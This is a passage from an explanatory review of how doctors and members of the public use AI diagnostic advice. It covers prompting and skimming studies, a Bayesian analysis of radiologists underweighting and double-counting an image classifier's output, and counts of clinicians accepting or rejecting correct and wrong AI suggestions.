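This source of loss is probably shrinking. A misleading list lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 10.4 points without extended reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings, and it barely affected Gemini 3 Pro. The three models that Lopez's team tested also regained the accuracy they had lost when the clinician's message began with a statement of uncertainty. The clinicians in these experiments were simulated, although GPT-4o also moved towards the clinician's list when the researchers used data from a trial with real clinicians.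 It is unclear how often the doctors in the GPT-4 trials stated their own opinion before asking for the model's.

### How much of the reply doctors read

When researchers test a language model alone, they grade its whole answer, but a doctor using it may read only a few words. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 American clinicians work through two hospital cases with a language model available. The clinicians gave the model rich details of the case in 82% of encounters. But in 86% they used it to look up facts, such as a dose or a drug's side effects, and in 70% they scanned the reply for a particular word or number.

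One clinician had already chosen an antibiotic plan and asked only how to adjust the dose of vancomycin for a patient with poor kidney function. The reply also discussed alternative treatments, but the clinician stopped reading after the dose. Another clinician described the model as "basically like UpToDate but faster". Clinicians who use a language model this way will rarely learn that it would have chosen a different treatment.

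A study of twelve people choosing antibiotics cannot show how many correct diagnoses doctors miss by skimming the AI's reply, but instruction does seem to reduce skimming. The researchers told five of the clinicians to write a note to a specialist, as they might in ordinary practice, and use it as their prompt. These clinicians engaged more deeply with the reply.

### Doctors trained to use the model

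If poor technique causes the shortfall, doctors who have learned to use a language model should come closer to its score. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested such doctors in Pakistan between December 2024 and May 2025. The doctors had received 20 hours of training, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi teaches. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), the trial's registry entry, lists the training topics as using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating the output.

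After the training, the researchers randomly assigned 60 doctors to use ordinary references alone or with the model. The doctors had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes, and 58 doctors finished. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025) reports average scores of 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it (confidence interval 5.5 to 17.5).

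The doctors therefore closed about seven-tenths of the gap between the control group and the machine, compared with about an eighth in the first GPT-4 trial. Training may explain much of the improvement, but the trial cannot establish this, because both groups received it. Isolating its effect would require comparing trained and untrained doctors who all had the model. The trials also differed in their control groups' scores, which were 42.6% in Pakistan and 74% in America on similar marking schemes, so the Pakistani doctors had far more to gain. Doctors who find cases difficult may also be more willing to copy the machine's answer, with or without training in writing prompts.

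A lack of basic training cannot fully explain the remaining gap of 11.5 points, because these doctors had practised writing prompts. Copying the machine every time would not have been ideal either. LUMS reports that doctors outperformed it in 31% of cases, and Qazi said that these involved warning signs and contextual factors that the machine seemed to have missed. Some of these wins may be luck, since scores vary from case to case, but a doctor who could tell when their own answer was better, and copied the machine otherwise, would outperform it.

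### Members of the public

The largest study of what gets lost when people consult a chatbot tested members of the public rather than doctors. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 British adults and gave each up to two of ten everyday medical scenarios. Participants had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home, and collected 600 responses per group.

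Given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the level of care about as well as these users did, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

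Bean's team also checked whether a relevant condition had come up in each conversation. GPT-4o named one in 94.7% of runs on its own but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants, and fewer than 34.5% of the participants using it included one in their final answer. The rate therefore fell by about 29 percentage points before the answer reached the user, and by at least another 31 afterwards.

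The transcripts suggest how this happened. The researchers read 30 of them closely. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, though seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The models' replies also varied. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. Participants had trouble choosing among the suggestions, too. Of the conditions the models mentioned, 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those in participants' final answers, so people chose only slightly better than chance.

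When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the model named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, and its results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. This is a reason to be cautious about the simulated clinicians in Lopez's experiments.

These results are only indirect evidence about doctors. Doctors know which symptoms matter and can judge whether a suggested disease fits, so they probably lose less at both stages. But unlike most lay people, they also start with a strong opinion of their own, which gives them a reason to reject a correct suggestion.

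### Advice never obtained and advice not used

One study of doctors' chats does separate the two kinds of loss. In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis* (Kim, Wihl and colleagues, 2025), six radiology residents diagnosed 40 difficult brain scans, using ordinary internet search for half and Perplexity, a chatbot search engine running on GPT-4, for the other half. When using the chatbot, they described each scan to it in words. They named up to three diagnoses per scan, and these included the right one in 61.4% of cases with the chatbot and 46.5% with ordinary search.

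The researchers then checked 113 of the chats for the right diagnosis:

| | Resident named it | Resident missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot had mentioned it | 60 | 13 |
| Chatbot had not mentioned it | 10 | 30 |

In 30 of the 43 cases the residents got wrong, the right diagnosis never appeared in the chat. Using every correct suggestion would have raised their accuracy only to 73%. So for these residents, failing to obtain the right diagnosis was a bigger problem than failing to use it.

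Some of the 30 failures began with the residents' descriptions. One resident left out the bubbly appearance of a rare tumour and got a list of vague possibilities. Others gave the wrong location for a lesion. But Kim and colleagues found incorrect or inaccurate descriptions in only 9.2% of cases, and they did not test the chatbot alone with expert descriptions, so it might have failed in many of the 30 cases even with better descriptions. The residents also did not necessarily reject the 13 suggestions they left unused. The chatbot mentioned an average of 7.6 diagnoses per case and the residents could submit only three, so they had to discard most of what they read.

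Nobody has published a similar count for the GPT-4 trials. Siden's team recorded what the doctors typed but did not check whether the replies were accurate. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the first trial did not measure why the doctors failed to match the AI, so poor prompting and doctors' dismissing correct suggestions both remain hypotheses. The scores alone don't show how much each contributed, because a doctor who never received the right diagnosis and one who ignored it submit the same wrong answer. The main radiology experiment avoided this problem by automatically showing every doctor the AI's output.

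## How radiologists weighed the machine's probabilities

In the main radiology experiment, the machine's probability for each finding appeared beside the X-ray. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists changed their assessments when they saw these probabilities, but that their diagnoses did not improve on average. Some of the radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the machine, which let the researchers estimate how much weight radiologists gave to the machine's evidence and how much to their own.

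### The experiment

The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's health system. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 were on the staff of Vinmec, a Vietnamese hospital group. The recruits were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed these patients. They used a slider to report the probability that each possible finding was present. Unless they had ruled a finding out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

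The main analysis covers two broad findings. One is airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs that may be fluid, pus or blood. The other is cardiomediastinal abnormality, a problem with the heart or the central part of the chest.

The machine was CheXpert, an image classifier that Stanford researchers published in 2019 after training it on 224,316 chest X-rays. It is old by current standards. It gives a probability for each finding but does not mark the suspicious area or provide an explanation. Its only input is the image, whereas radiologists normally also have the treating doctor's notes, the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. This clinical history can change what an image means. An opacity in a patient with a persistent cough is probably pus from pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

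The researchers showed or withheld the machine's probabilities and the clinical history independently, which made four conditions. They used three designs:

- In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- In the second, the 33 Vinmec radiologists each read 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
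- In the third, 35 radiologists each read 50 patients without the machine and then read them again with it.

The first design cannot show how a radiologist's view of a particular patient changes. The second can show this only if the radiologists forget what they saw two weeks earlier. The third does not depend on forgetting, but it mixes the effect of the machine with that of a second look. The average effect of the machine was similar in all three.

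Ignorance of the machine is unlikely to explain the results. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy in earlier research, studied 50 example images with its output and had to answer questions about it correctly. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought it was inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. Some radiologists could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this made no clear difference.

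To set the diagnostic standard, five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, each with at least ten years' experience, read every case with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average of the probabilities they assigned was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with a panel of experts. Even where a definitive test exists, doctors order it mainly for patients they already suspect of having the disease.

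### No improvement on average

The machine's area under the ROC curve was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Most of them would have agreed with the panel more closely if they had copied the machine's probabilities. The researchers calculated that an ideal combination of the machine's probability and an unaided radiologist's would reach 0.88, higher than 86% of the radiologists. This combination beat the machine alone, so the radiologists evidently had some information that the machine lacked.

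Seeing the machine's output moved the radiologists' probabilities closer to the machine's. The average difference was 21 percentage points without the output, and seeing it reduced this gap by 18.3%, or about 4 points. But the radiologists' probabilities got no closer to the panel's verdict (counted as 0% or 100%). That gap averaged about 23 points without the machine's output and an estimated 0.3 points more with it, a difference well within the margin of error.

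Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the gap by 0.9 points, or 4%. This small improvement shows that the radiologists could use extra information in this experiment. History helped about as much whether or not they saw the machine's probabilities. Radiologists took about 4% longer per patient when they saw those probabilities.

The machine's lead over the radiologists depends heavily on the standard used to score them. When Agarwal's team scored everyone against the average of the other participants instead of the Mount Sinai panel, the machine beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. The panel and the participants agreed on about 89% of verdicts, so the other 11% or so determined whether the machine looked better than most radiologists or about average. The finding that radiologists didn't improve with the machine's help depends less on the standard. Across the alternative standards,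 the effect of seeing the machine's output ranged from bringing radiologists 0.6 points closer to the standard to moving them 1.9 points further away.

### Help and harm that cancel out

The average effect was close to zero because large effects in opposite directions cancelled out. When the machine gave a finding a probability below 20%, seeing its output brought the radiologists' assessments closer to the panel's. When the probability was in the middle of the range, their assessments moved further from the panel's and they made more wrong decisions about follow-up. Seeing the output also improved the assessments of radiologists who were initially unsure, but worsened those of radiologists who were already confident that a finding was absent.

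By the theorem on free evidence, someone who weighs the machine's output correctly should do at least as well with it, on average, as without it, which makes this kind of harm hard to reconcile with correct weighing.

The gap from the panel's verdict is an imperfect measure because it can grow even when a radiologist's estimate becomes more accurate. Suppose the correct probability for a group of patients is 40%. A radiologist who reports 10% for all of them will be off by 90 points for the 40% who have the disease and by 10 points for the rest, an average of 42 points. A radiologist who correctly reports 40% will be off by an average of 48 points. The researchers estimated that a radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would still have improved on this measure across the whole range of machine predictions, so the measure alone does not explain why the real radiologists got worse.

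### The updating equation

To identify the mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' judgments with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule is easiest to follow with odds. A probability of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9, or one case with the disease for every nine without it. A probability of 50% equals odds of 1 to 1.

The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often it occurs when the disease is present than when it is absent. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by this ratio. With odds of 1 to 9 and evidence of 9 to 1, the new odds are 1 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it easy to give each piece of evidence its own weight:

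reported log-odds = *b* × log-likelihood ratio of the machine's output + *d* × own log-odds

The terms are as follows:

- The *reported log-odds* come from the probability the radiologist reports after seeing the machine's output.
- The *log-likelihood ratio* measures how strongly the machine's output points towards disease (above zero) or away from it (below zero).
- The *own log-odds* come from the probability the same radiologist gives for the same patient without the machine.
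- The weights *b* and *d* are both 1 for someone who updates correctly.

*Automation neglect* means that *b* is smaller than *d*, so the radiologist gives the machine's evidence too little weight relative to their own. *Automation bias*, which other studies of clinicians have found, means that *b* is larger than *d*.

A radiologist can also use the wrong likelihood ratio. The machine and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so the radiologist has already taken part of the machine's evidence into account. The correct ratio measures only what the machine's output adds. *Signal dependence neglect* means using the ratio for the machine's output alone, as if that output were independent of what the radiologist had seen.

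The experiment confirmed that the two sources overlap, but only partly. Among patients whom the panel judged free of a finding, radiologists working without the machine gave higher probabilities to the X-rays that the machine also rated higher. But among X-rays that the machine rated about equally, these radiologists gave higher probabilities when the finding was present, so they were detecting something the machine had missed.

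The hardest thing to estimate was how much the machine's output should have changed each radiologist's probability. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from the machine's probabilities and the radiologist's unaided ones. They took the correct update to be the difference between this prediction and the radiologist's unaided probability. To estimate how much a radiologist would update if they treated the machine's evidence as independent of their own, the researchers compared the machine's information with how common the finding was. They also used other radiologists' readings of the same patients to correct for random variation in each radiologist's unaided reports.

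They fitted the equation to 11,420 assessments from the second and third designs, under three assumptions about what radiologists take into account when judging the machine's evidence. The last column measures misfit, so lower is better.

| What the radiologist allows for | *b* | *d* | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (treats the machine's evidence as independent) | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Overlap with their own view of the same finding | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
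| Overlap across all the findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The first version fitted the data far better than the two alternatives, which statistical tests rejected. In this version, the radiologists made both mistakes. They treated the machine's evidence as if none of it overlapped with their own, and they gave it a weight of only 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own view. A weight of 0.26 reduces evidence of 9 to 1 to about 1.8 to 1, since 9 to the power of 0.26 is about 1.8.

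### When the machine's evidence counts for too little

The consequences depend on how probable disease must be before a radiologist decides to act. The researchers inferred this threshold from the radiologists' recommendations. In the median estimate, a radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, which makes follow-up worthwhile when the probability of disease is above one third. Radiologists differed a great deal, and the middle half of the estimates implies thresholds between about 21% and 56%.

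Suppose that a radiologist with a threshold of one third looks at an X-ray and puts the probability of an opacity at 10%. The machine's output is nine times as common when an opacity is present as when it is absent, even after allowing for everything the radiologist has seen. The correct calculation is:

1/9 × 9 = 1, or odds of 1 to 1, which is a probability of 50%

A radiologist who uses the estimated weights raises each number to the power of its weight before multiplying:

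(1/9)^0.88 × 9^0.26 ≈ 0.145 × 1.77 ≈ 0.26, which is a probability of about 20%

The radiologist has taken the machine's probability into account by doubling their estimate to 20%. But that is still below the threshold, so the patient does not get the follow-up that the evidence justifies.

The radiologist in this example makes the same decision they would have made unaided. More generally, if a radiologist's only mistake is underweighting the machine, seeing its output cannot make their decisions worse on average. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for the case where *d* is exactly 1 and the radiologist uses the correct likelihood ratio.

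If the radiologist's own log-odds are *x* and the correct log-likelihood ratio for the machine's evidence is *L*, the correct log-odds are *x* + *L*. A radiologist who gives that evidence a weight *b* below 1 stops at *x* + *bL*, between their own view and the correct answer. If this partial move crosses the threshold for follow-up, the full move would cross it too. So whenever the machine changes this radiologist's decision, the new decision is the correct one given all the evidence, though it may still turn out wrong for a particular patient.

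This guarantee does not hold for a radiologist with automation bias, who can overshoot the correct answer and cross a threshold they should not have crossed. It also fails if *d* is not exactly 1. With *d* at 0.88, a radiologist moves their own estimate slightly towards 50% whenever they see the machine's output. Someone who was at 32% would report 34% even if the output contained no information, and would wrongly recommend follow-up. The shift changes the recommendation only when the estimate is close to the threshold, and the researchers treat 0.88 as near enough to 1 for the theory to be useful.

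### When the same evidence counts twice

Signal dependence neglect can do more damage, because it can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability of disease at 30%, and the machine gives a middling probability. Most healthy X-rays get a probability close to zero, so among all patients, a middling one is twice as common in those with the disease as in those without it. Taken alone, it favours disease by 2 to 1.

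But the radiologist already knows about the shadow. Among X-rays with a shadow like this one, those of patients with the disease usually get a high probability from the machine, and a middling one is slightly more common in patients without the disease. Given what the radiologist has seen, the evidence is therefore 0.8 to 1, which counts slightly against disease. The correct calculation starts from odds of 3 to 7:

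3/7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.34, which is a probability of about 26%

A radiologist who treats the machine's evidence as independent, and uses the estimated weights, gets:

(3/7)^0.88 × 2^0.26 ≈ 0.474 × 1.20 ≈ 0.57, which is a probability of about 36%

Unaided, this radiologist would have stayed at 30% and correctly recommended no follow-up. Although the machine's output contained useful information, seeing it moves their estimate above the threshold of one third, and they recommend follow-up that the evidence does not justify.

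The experimental results fit this example. When the machine's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it reported higher probabilities than radiologists who did not, although correct updating would have lowered them. Predictions in this range were also the ones that made radiologists less accurate.

In the second example, underweighting the machine's evidence reduces the error. If the radiologist had given full weight to both the machine's evidence and their own, while still treating the two as independent, they would have reported 46% instead of 36%. Training radiologists to trust the machine more could therefore make their estimates less accurate if they continued to count the shared evidence twice.

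Another group, at MIT and Northwestern University, wrote two theoretical papers on when double-counting does harm. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) imagine a pool of clues, some held by the person, some by the machine, and some by both. The *overlap* is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. In their model, a person who treats the machine's evidence as independent still benefits when the overlap is low. At intermediate levels, a weak machine makes the person worse and only a sufficiently capable one helps. When the overlap is high, it is always better to let one of them decide alone.

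Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, added underweighting to this model. They found that a more capable machine can reduce the accuracy of a person who double-counts, but only if the overlap is greater than 1 minus half the weight the person gives the machine. That threshold is 50% at full weight and 87% at a weight of 0.26. The best amount of trust therefore depends on how much the machine's information duplicates the person's own, and it isn't always full trust.

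Kong's team also estimated this weight from data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. These people gave the model's evidence 0.285 of the correct weight, close to the radiologists' 0.26. The two estimates come from different equations, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But severe underweighting is evidently not limited to radiologists or old image classifiers. Double-counting was harder to measure in these data because people's information overlapped relatively little with the models'.

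### How well the two mistakes explain the results

To test the updating model, Agarwal and colleagues calculated how far the machine's output should have moved the radiologist from each unaided assessment, and how far it would move one who treated it as independent. They sorted the assessments by whether the second move was in the right direction and whether it was too large. The table shows how much the machine's output changed the radiologists' average gap from the panel, in percentage points. Negative numbers are improvements.

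| Effect of treating the evidence as independent | Share of assessments | Observed change | With correct updating | In the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 | −1.8 |
| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 | +2.3 |

The observed changes have the signs the model predicts. Radiologists did worse with the machine in the assessments where double-counting would mislead them, whereas a version of the model with underweighting but no double-counting predicted an improvement of 6.0 points there. A large gain in a quarter of the assessments offset smaller losses in the rest. Weighted by their shares of the assessments, the three observed changes add up to about +0.2 points, close to the overall result of no improvement.

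The model predicts the sizes of the changes less well. In the first row, radiologists improved by 9.5 points, but the fitted model predicted only 1.8. The model is therefore better evidence about the kinds of mistake radiologists made than about how much each mistake affected their performance.

The evidence for signal dependence neglect is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. Radiologists' stated probabilities may not match how often the disease is present. When a radiologist says "5%", for example, the true rate may be 15%. When the researchers corrected the unaided probabilities for this, the estimate of *b*, the weight on the machine's evidence, rose from 0.26 to 0.60, and *d*, the weight on the radiologists' own evidence, fell from 0.88 to 0.64. By this estimate, radiologists gave the machine's evidence almost as much weight as their own, and too little weight to both.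 Automation neglect therefore almost disappears after the correction. Signal dependence neglect remains, because the version of the model with double-counting still fitted much better than the others. The researchers registered the experiment in advance, but not the updating model.

Fear of being sued might be a simpler explanation, but it would account for only part of the results. A radiologist who worried about missing a disease might raise a probability when the machine's was higher but refuse to lower it when the machine's was lower. This would explain why middling predictions made radiologists report higher probabilities, but not why they improved when the machine was confident that a finding was absent, because in those cases they lowered their probabilities on average.

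Practice did not seem to help. The Vinmec radiologists attended four sessions over several weeks and benefited no more from the machine in the last than in the first. The researchers leave open whether training or longer experience would correct the mistakes. Clinical use lasts far longer than the experiment did, and a hospital could tell radiologists when they had wrongly overruled the machine. The researchers calculate that, if the mistakes persist, it would be better to give most cases to either the radiologist or the machine alone. They also caution that their results may not apply to generative AI, such as language models, which can give reasons for an answer.

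### Which radiologists benefited

The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 describe radiologists as a group. Individuals varied, and 48% of them improved on average when they saw the machine's output. A hospital that could identify these radiologists in advance could show the machine's output only to them.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested whether they could predict which radiologists would benefit from the machine's help. They analysed 140 radiologists from the first two designs and all 15 findings for which the machine gave a probability. Averaged over the findings, the machine's effect on individual radiologists ranged from making their probabilities 1.3 points less accurate to 1.4 points more accurate. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict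 who would benefit, either separately or combined.

Unaided skill did not reliably predict how much a radiologist benefited from the machine either, which is surprising because weaker radiologists have more to gain from a good one. Yu's team measured each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and the benefit from the machine on others. They did this because some radiologists score badly on a set of cases through bad luck and are likely to score better next time even without the machine, which can make it seem to have helped them. With separate sets of cases, the apparent link between lower skill and greater benefit shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

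When the machine's probability was within 20 points of the panel's average, radiologists who saw it became 0.7 points more accurate. When it was off by more than 80 points, they became 16.8 points less accurate, although such large errors were rare. Radiologists who give the machine too little weight on average can therefore still make serious mistakes by following it. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of a bad prediction, because an X-ray that the machine misreads may also be unusual in ways that affect the radiologist.

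In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) found that how well radiologists know their own accuracy is a more promising predictor. He used all 227 radiologists and the same 15 findings, and counted an assessment as correct if it was on the same side of 50% as the panel's. A radiologist's confidence was the probability they gave to the answer they chose, so someone who reported a 20% chance of disease was 80% confident that it was absent. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a 5-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

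Among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, those with a smaller gap gained more from the machine. A gap one standard deviation smaller was associated with an additional gain of 0.49 points (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.93). That is nearly as large as the average gain on this measure, which was 0.52 points, from 90.1% correct without the machine to 90.6% with it. Among radiologists with similar gaps, those who were less accurate unaided gained more.

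The updating equation suggests why self-knowledge might matter. Suppose the correct probability of a finding is 10% before the machine's output, and the output is evidence of 9 to 1 in favor of the finding. A radiologist who starts at 10% should end at 50%. An overconfident radiologist who starts at 2% will reach only about 16%, even if they give the machine's evidence the right weight, and will miss the finding. This mechanism is plausible, but Martin's analysis did not test it.

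The result is also fragile. The gap between confidence and accuracy predicted nothing until Martin took account of how accurate each radiologist was. In several alternative analyses, including one restricted to the first design and one with a different measure of calibration, the association was in the same direction but not statistically significant. It did match an earlier experiment by Martin and colleagues, in which members of the public judged from photographs whether people were over 21. For now, a hospital would learn more by following Yu and colleagues' suggestion to test each radiologist with and without the machine on cases like its own.

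## Accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much the AI's output changed a radiologist's probability estimate. Most doctors have to settle on a single answer, which is either right or wrong. If a study records that answer before and after the doctor sees the AI's, readers can work out from a few counts where the team gained or lost accuracy.

### How disagreements determine the team's score

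Before the doctor sees any advice, each case falls into one of four groups: both the doctor and the AI are right, both are wrong, only the doctor is right, or only the AI is right. If doctors change an answer only when the AI disagrees, and never find the right answer when neither had it at first, the team gets every case in which both were right and none in which both were wrong. The rest of its score then depends on what the doctor does when exactly one of them is right.

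The *acceptance rate* is how often doctors switch to the AI's answer when they are initially wrong and the AI is right. The *resistance rate* is how often they keep their own answer when they are right and the AI is wrong. A doctor who could always tell which answer was right would score 100% on both.

The machine and the team both get the cases in which both were right, so these cancel when one score is subtracted from the other:

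team accuracy − machine accuracy = (share of cases with only the doctor right × resistance rate) − (share with only the machine right × (1 − acceptance rate))

The same subtraction for the unaided doctor gives:

team accuracy − doctor's accuracy = (share with only the machine right × acceptance rate) − (share with only the doctor right × (1 − resistance rate))

The first equation implies that a team outperforms the AI alone only if the doctor correctly overrules the AI more often than they mistakenly overrule it. Mistaken overrulings measure *selective discounting*, which means giving the AI's output too little weight specifically when the AI is right and the doctor is wrong.

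In the example used earlier to define augmentation, unaided doctors got 70 of 100 cases right, the machine 90 and the team 78. Suppose that both the doctor and the machine were right in 65 cases, only the doctor in 5 and only the machine in 25. With an acceptance rate of 40%, the team gets 10 of those 25 cases right, and with a resistance rate of 60%, it gets 3 of the 5 right, for a total of 65 + 10 + 3 = 78. The team gets 12 fewer cases right than the machine because overruling the machine corrected 3 errors and introduced 15.

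Doctors who respond to advice very differently could get the same score of 78. A doctor who never gave up a right answer would score 78 by accepting only 32% of the AI's correct advice, while one who gave up every right answer that the AI contradicted would have to accept 52%. The first doctor needs to listen to the AI more, and the second needs to question it more. The GPT-4 trials compared separate groups of doctors, so they cannot show which kind of doctor took part.

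### Physicians answering dermatology questions

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) does report these counts, for 46 physicians who worked in dermatology in 21 countries. The physicians used CORA, an AI system that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, then uses a language model to answer from the passages it finds and cite them. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered unaided, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

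This produced 736 decisions:

| Before the advice | Decisions | Physician right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only the machine right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician right | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

The physicians were right 70.8% of the time unaided and 82.6% with CORA. CORA itself was right in 644 of the decisions (473 + 171), or 87.5%, calculated here from the paper's counts. The team therefore did better than the physicians alone (augmentation) but worse than CORA alone (no synergy).

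Physicians accepted the AI's advice in 64.3% of cases where only the AI was right (confidence interval 57 to 71) and rejected it in 64.6% of cases where only the physician was right (51 to 78). Although these rates are almost equal, physicians lost more right answers than they saved, because the AI was the only one right far more often. Rejecting correct advice lost 61 right answers (8.3 percentage points), while rejecting wrong advice saved 31 (4.2 points), a net loss of 30. The team finished 36 answers behind the AI because physicians also abandoned six right answers that the AI agreed with, which the equation assumes will not happen.

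The team could have outperformed the AI. If the physicians had kept the answers on which both agreed and picked the right side of every disagreement, they would have been right in 692 decisions, or 94%. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, giving up their own answer in 64% of the cases where only the AI was right, compared with 35% of those where only they were right. But this ability was too weak to justify overruling the AI as often as they did. In the 219 disagreements where one of the two was right, the physicians ended up with the right answer 141 times, while always siding with the AI would have given 171 right answers.

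Rejecting wrong advice more often would not have been enough for the physicians to match the AI alone. Even if they had kept all 48 of the right answers that the AI contradicted, they would still have lost 61 by rejecting correct advice. If they had rejected wrong advice only as often as they actually did, they would have needed to accept about 82% of the correct advice to match the AI, leaving aside the six answers they dropped without any disagreement.

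The counts may overstate the gain over unaided physicians. Everyone answered unaided first, so some corrections may have come from thinking again rather than from CORA, and no group made a second attempt with ordinary references for comparison. Chanda and colleagues also used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough evidence, which probably made CORA look better.

### Dropping an answer the machine agreed with

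A low acceptance rate does not prove that doctors lost much accuracy by rejecting advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked three professors of otology, five senior residents and five junior residents to diagnose 100 endoscope images of the eardrum. Three months later, the doctors diagnosed the same images again, this time with an image classifier's answers. The main task was to decide whether each image showed chronic infection with a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither.

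The AI alone scored 95.0%. With its help, the professors rose from 78.7% to 89.7%, the senior residents from 65.0% to 93.8%, and the junior residents from 54.4% to 86.6%. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, the professors adopted the AI's answer 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. The professors seem to have finished below the senior residents because they trusted their own diagnoses too much.

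According to the published counts, however, the professors gave 269 right answers out of 300 and the AI 285, a gap of 16. The professors kept 11 right answers that the AI contradicted and rejected its correct advice 13 or 14 times, so overruling it lowered their score by a net two or three answers. Most of the gap came from 13 or 14 images that they had diagnosed correctly three months earlier and now got wrong, although the AI agreed with their first answer. Among all 13 clinicians, such changes account for 33 of the 64 answers by which they trailed the AI.

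Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to ordinary variation between readings. A doctor who looks at a hard image twice will sometimes interpret it differently, and copying the AI would remove that variation along with the doctor's judgement. In the dermatology study, where physicians revised their answers immediately, only six of the 736 decisions changed in this way. Studies with months between the two readings can therefore exaggerate selective discounting unless researchers separate the cases in which the doctor and the AI agreed.

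### Why a better machine can widen the gap

As an AI becomes more accurate, cases where only the doctor is right become rarer, and cases where only the AI is right become more common. Suppose doctors working alone are right 70% of the time, and that they accept 64% of correct advice and reject 65% of wrong advice. The table applies these rates to three hypothetical AIs, with figures given as shares of all cases.

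| Machine alone | Only the doctor right | Only the machine right | Team | Team's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 18% | 79% | 1 point |
| 90% | 4% | 24% | 84% | 6 points |
| 99% | 0% | 29% | 89% | 10 points |

The team improves each time, but more slowly than the machine. In the last row, the doctor is right in 70% of cases and only the machine is right in another 29%. The doctor accepts the machine's correct advice in 64% of that 29%, which brings the team to about 89%. The machine is now right whenever the doctor is, so rejecting its advice lowers accuracy except in the 1% of cases where both are wrong. To come within a percentage point of the machine's accuracy, the doctor would have to accept about 97% of its correct advice.

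The gap would grow more slowly, or even shrink, if doctors accepted more advice as they learned how good the machine is. There is little reason to assume this happens by itself, because the Vietnamese radiologists in the Stanford experiment got no better at using the machine over four sessions.

Accuracy also counts every error equally, though some errors harm patients more than others. When the dermatologists overruled the AI, they corrected 31 wrong answers and replaced 61 right ones with wrong ones. If the errors they prevented had been at least twice as serious as the errors they caused, overruling the AI would have done more good than harm. A doctor who overrules a 99% accurate AI only when it has missed an emergency may be worth having even if the team's accuracy barely changes.

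### When the advice is wrong

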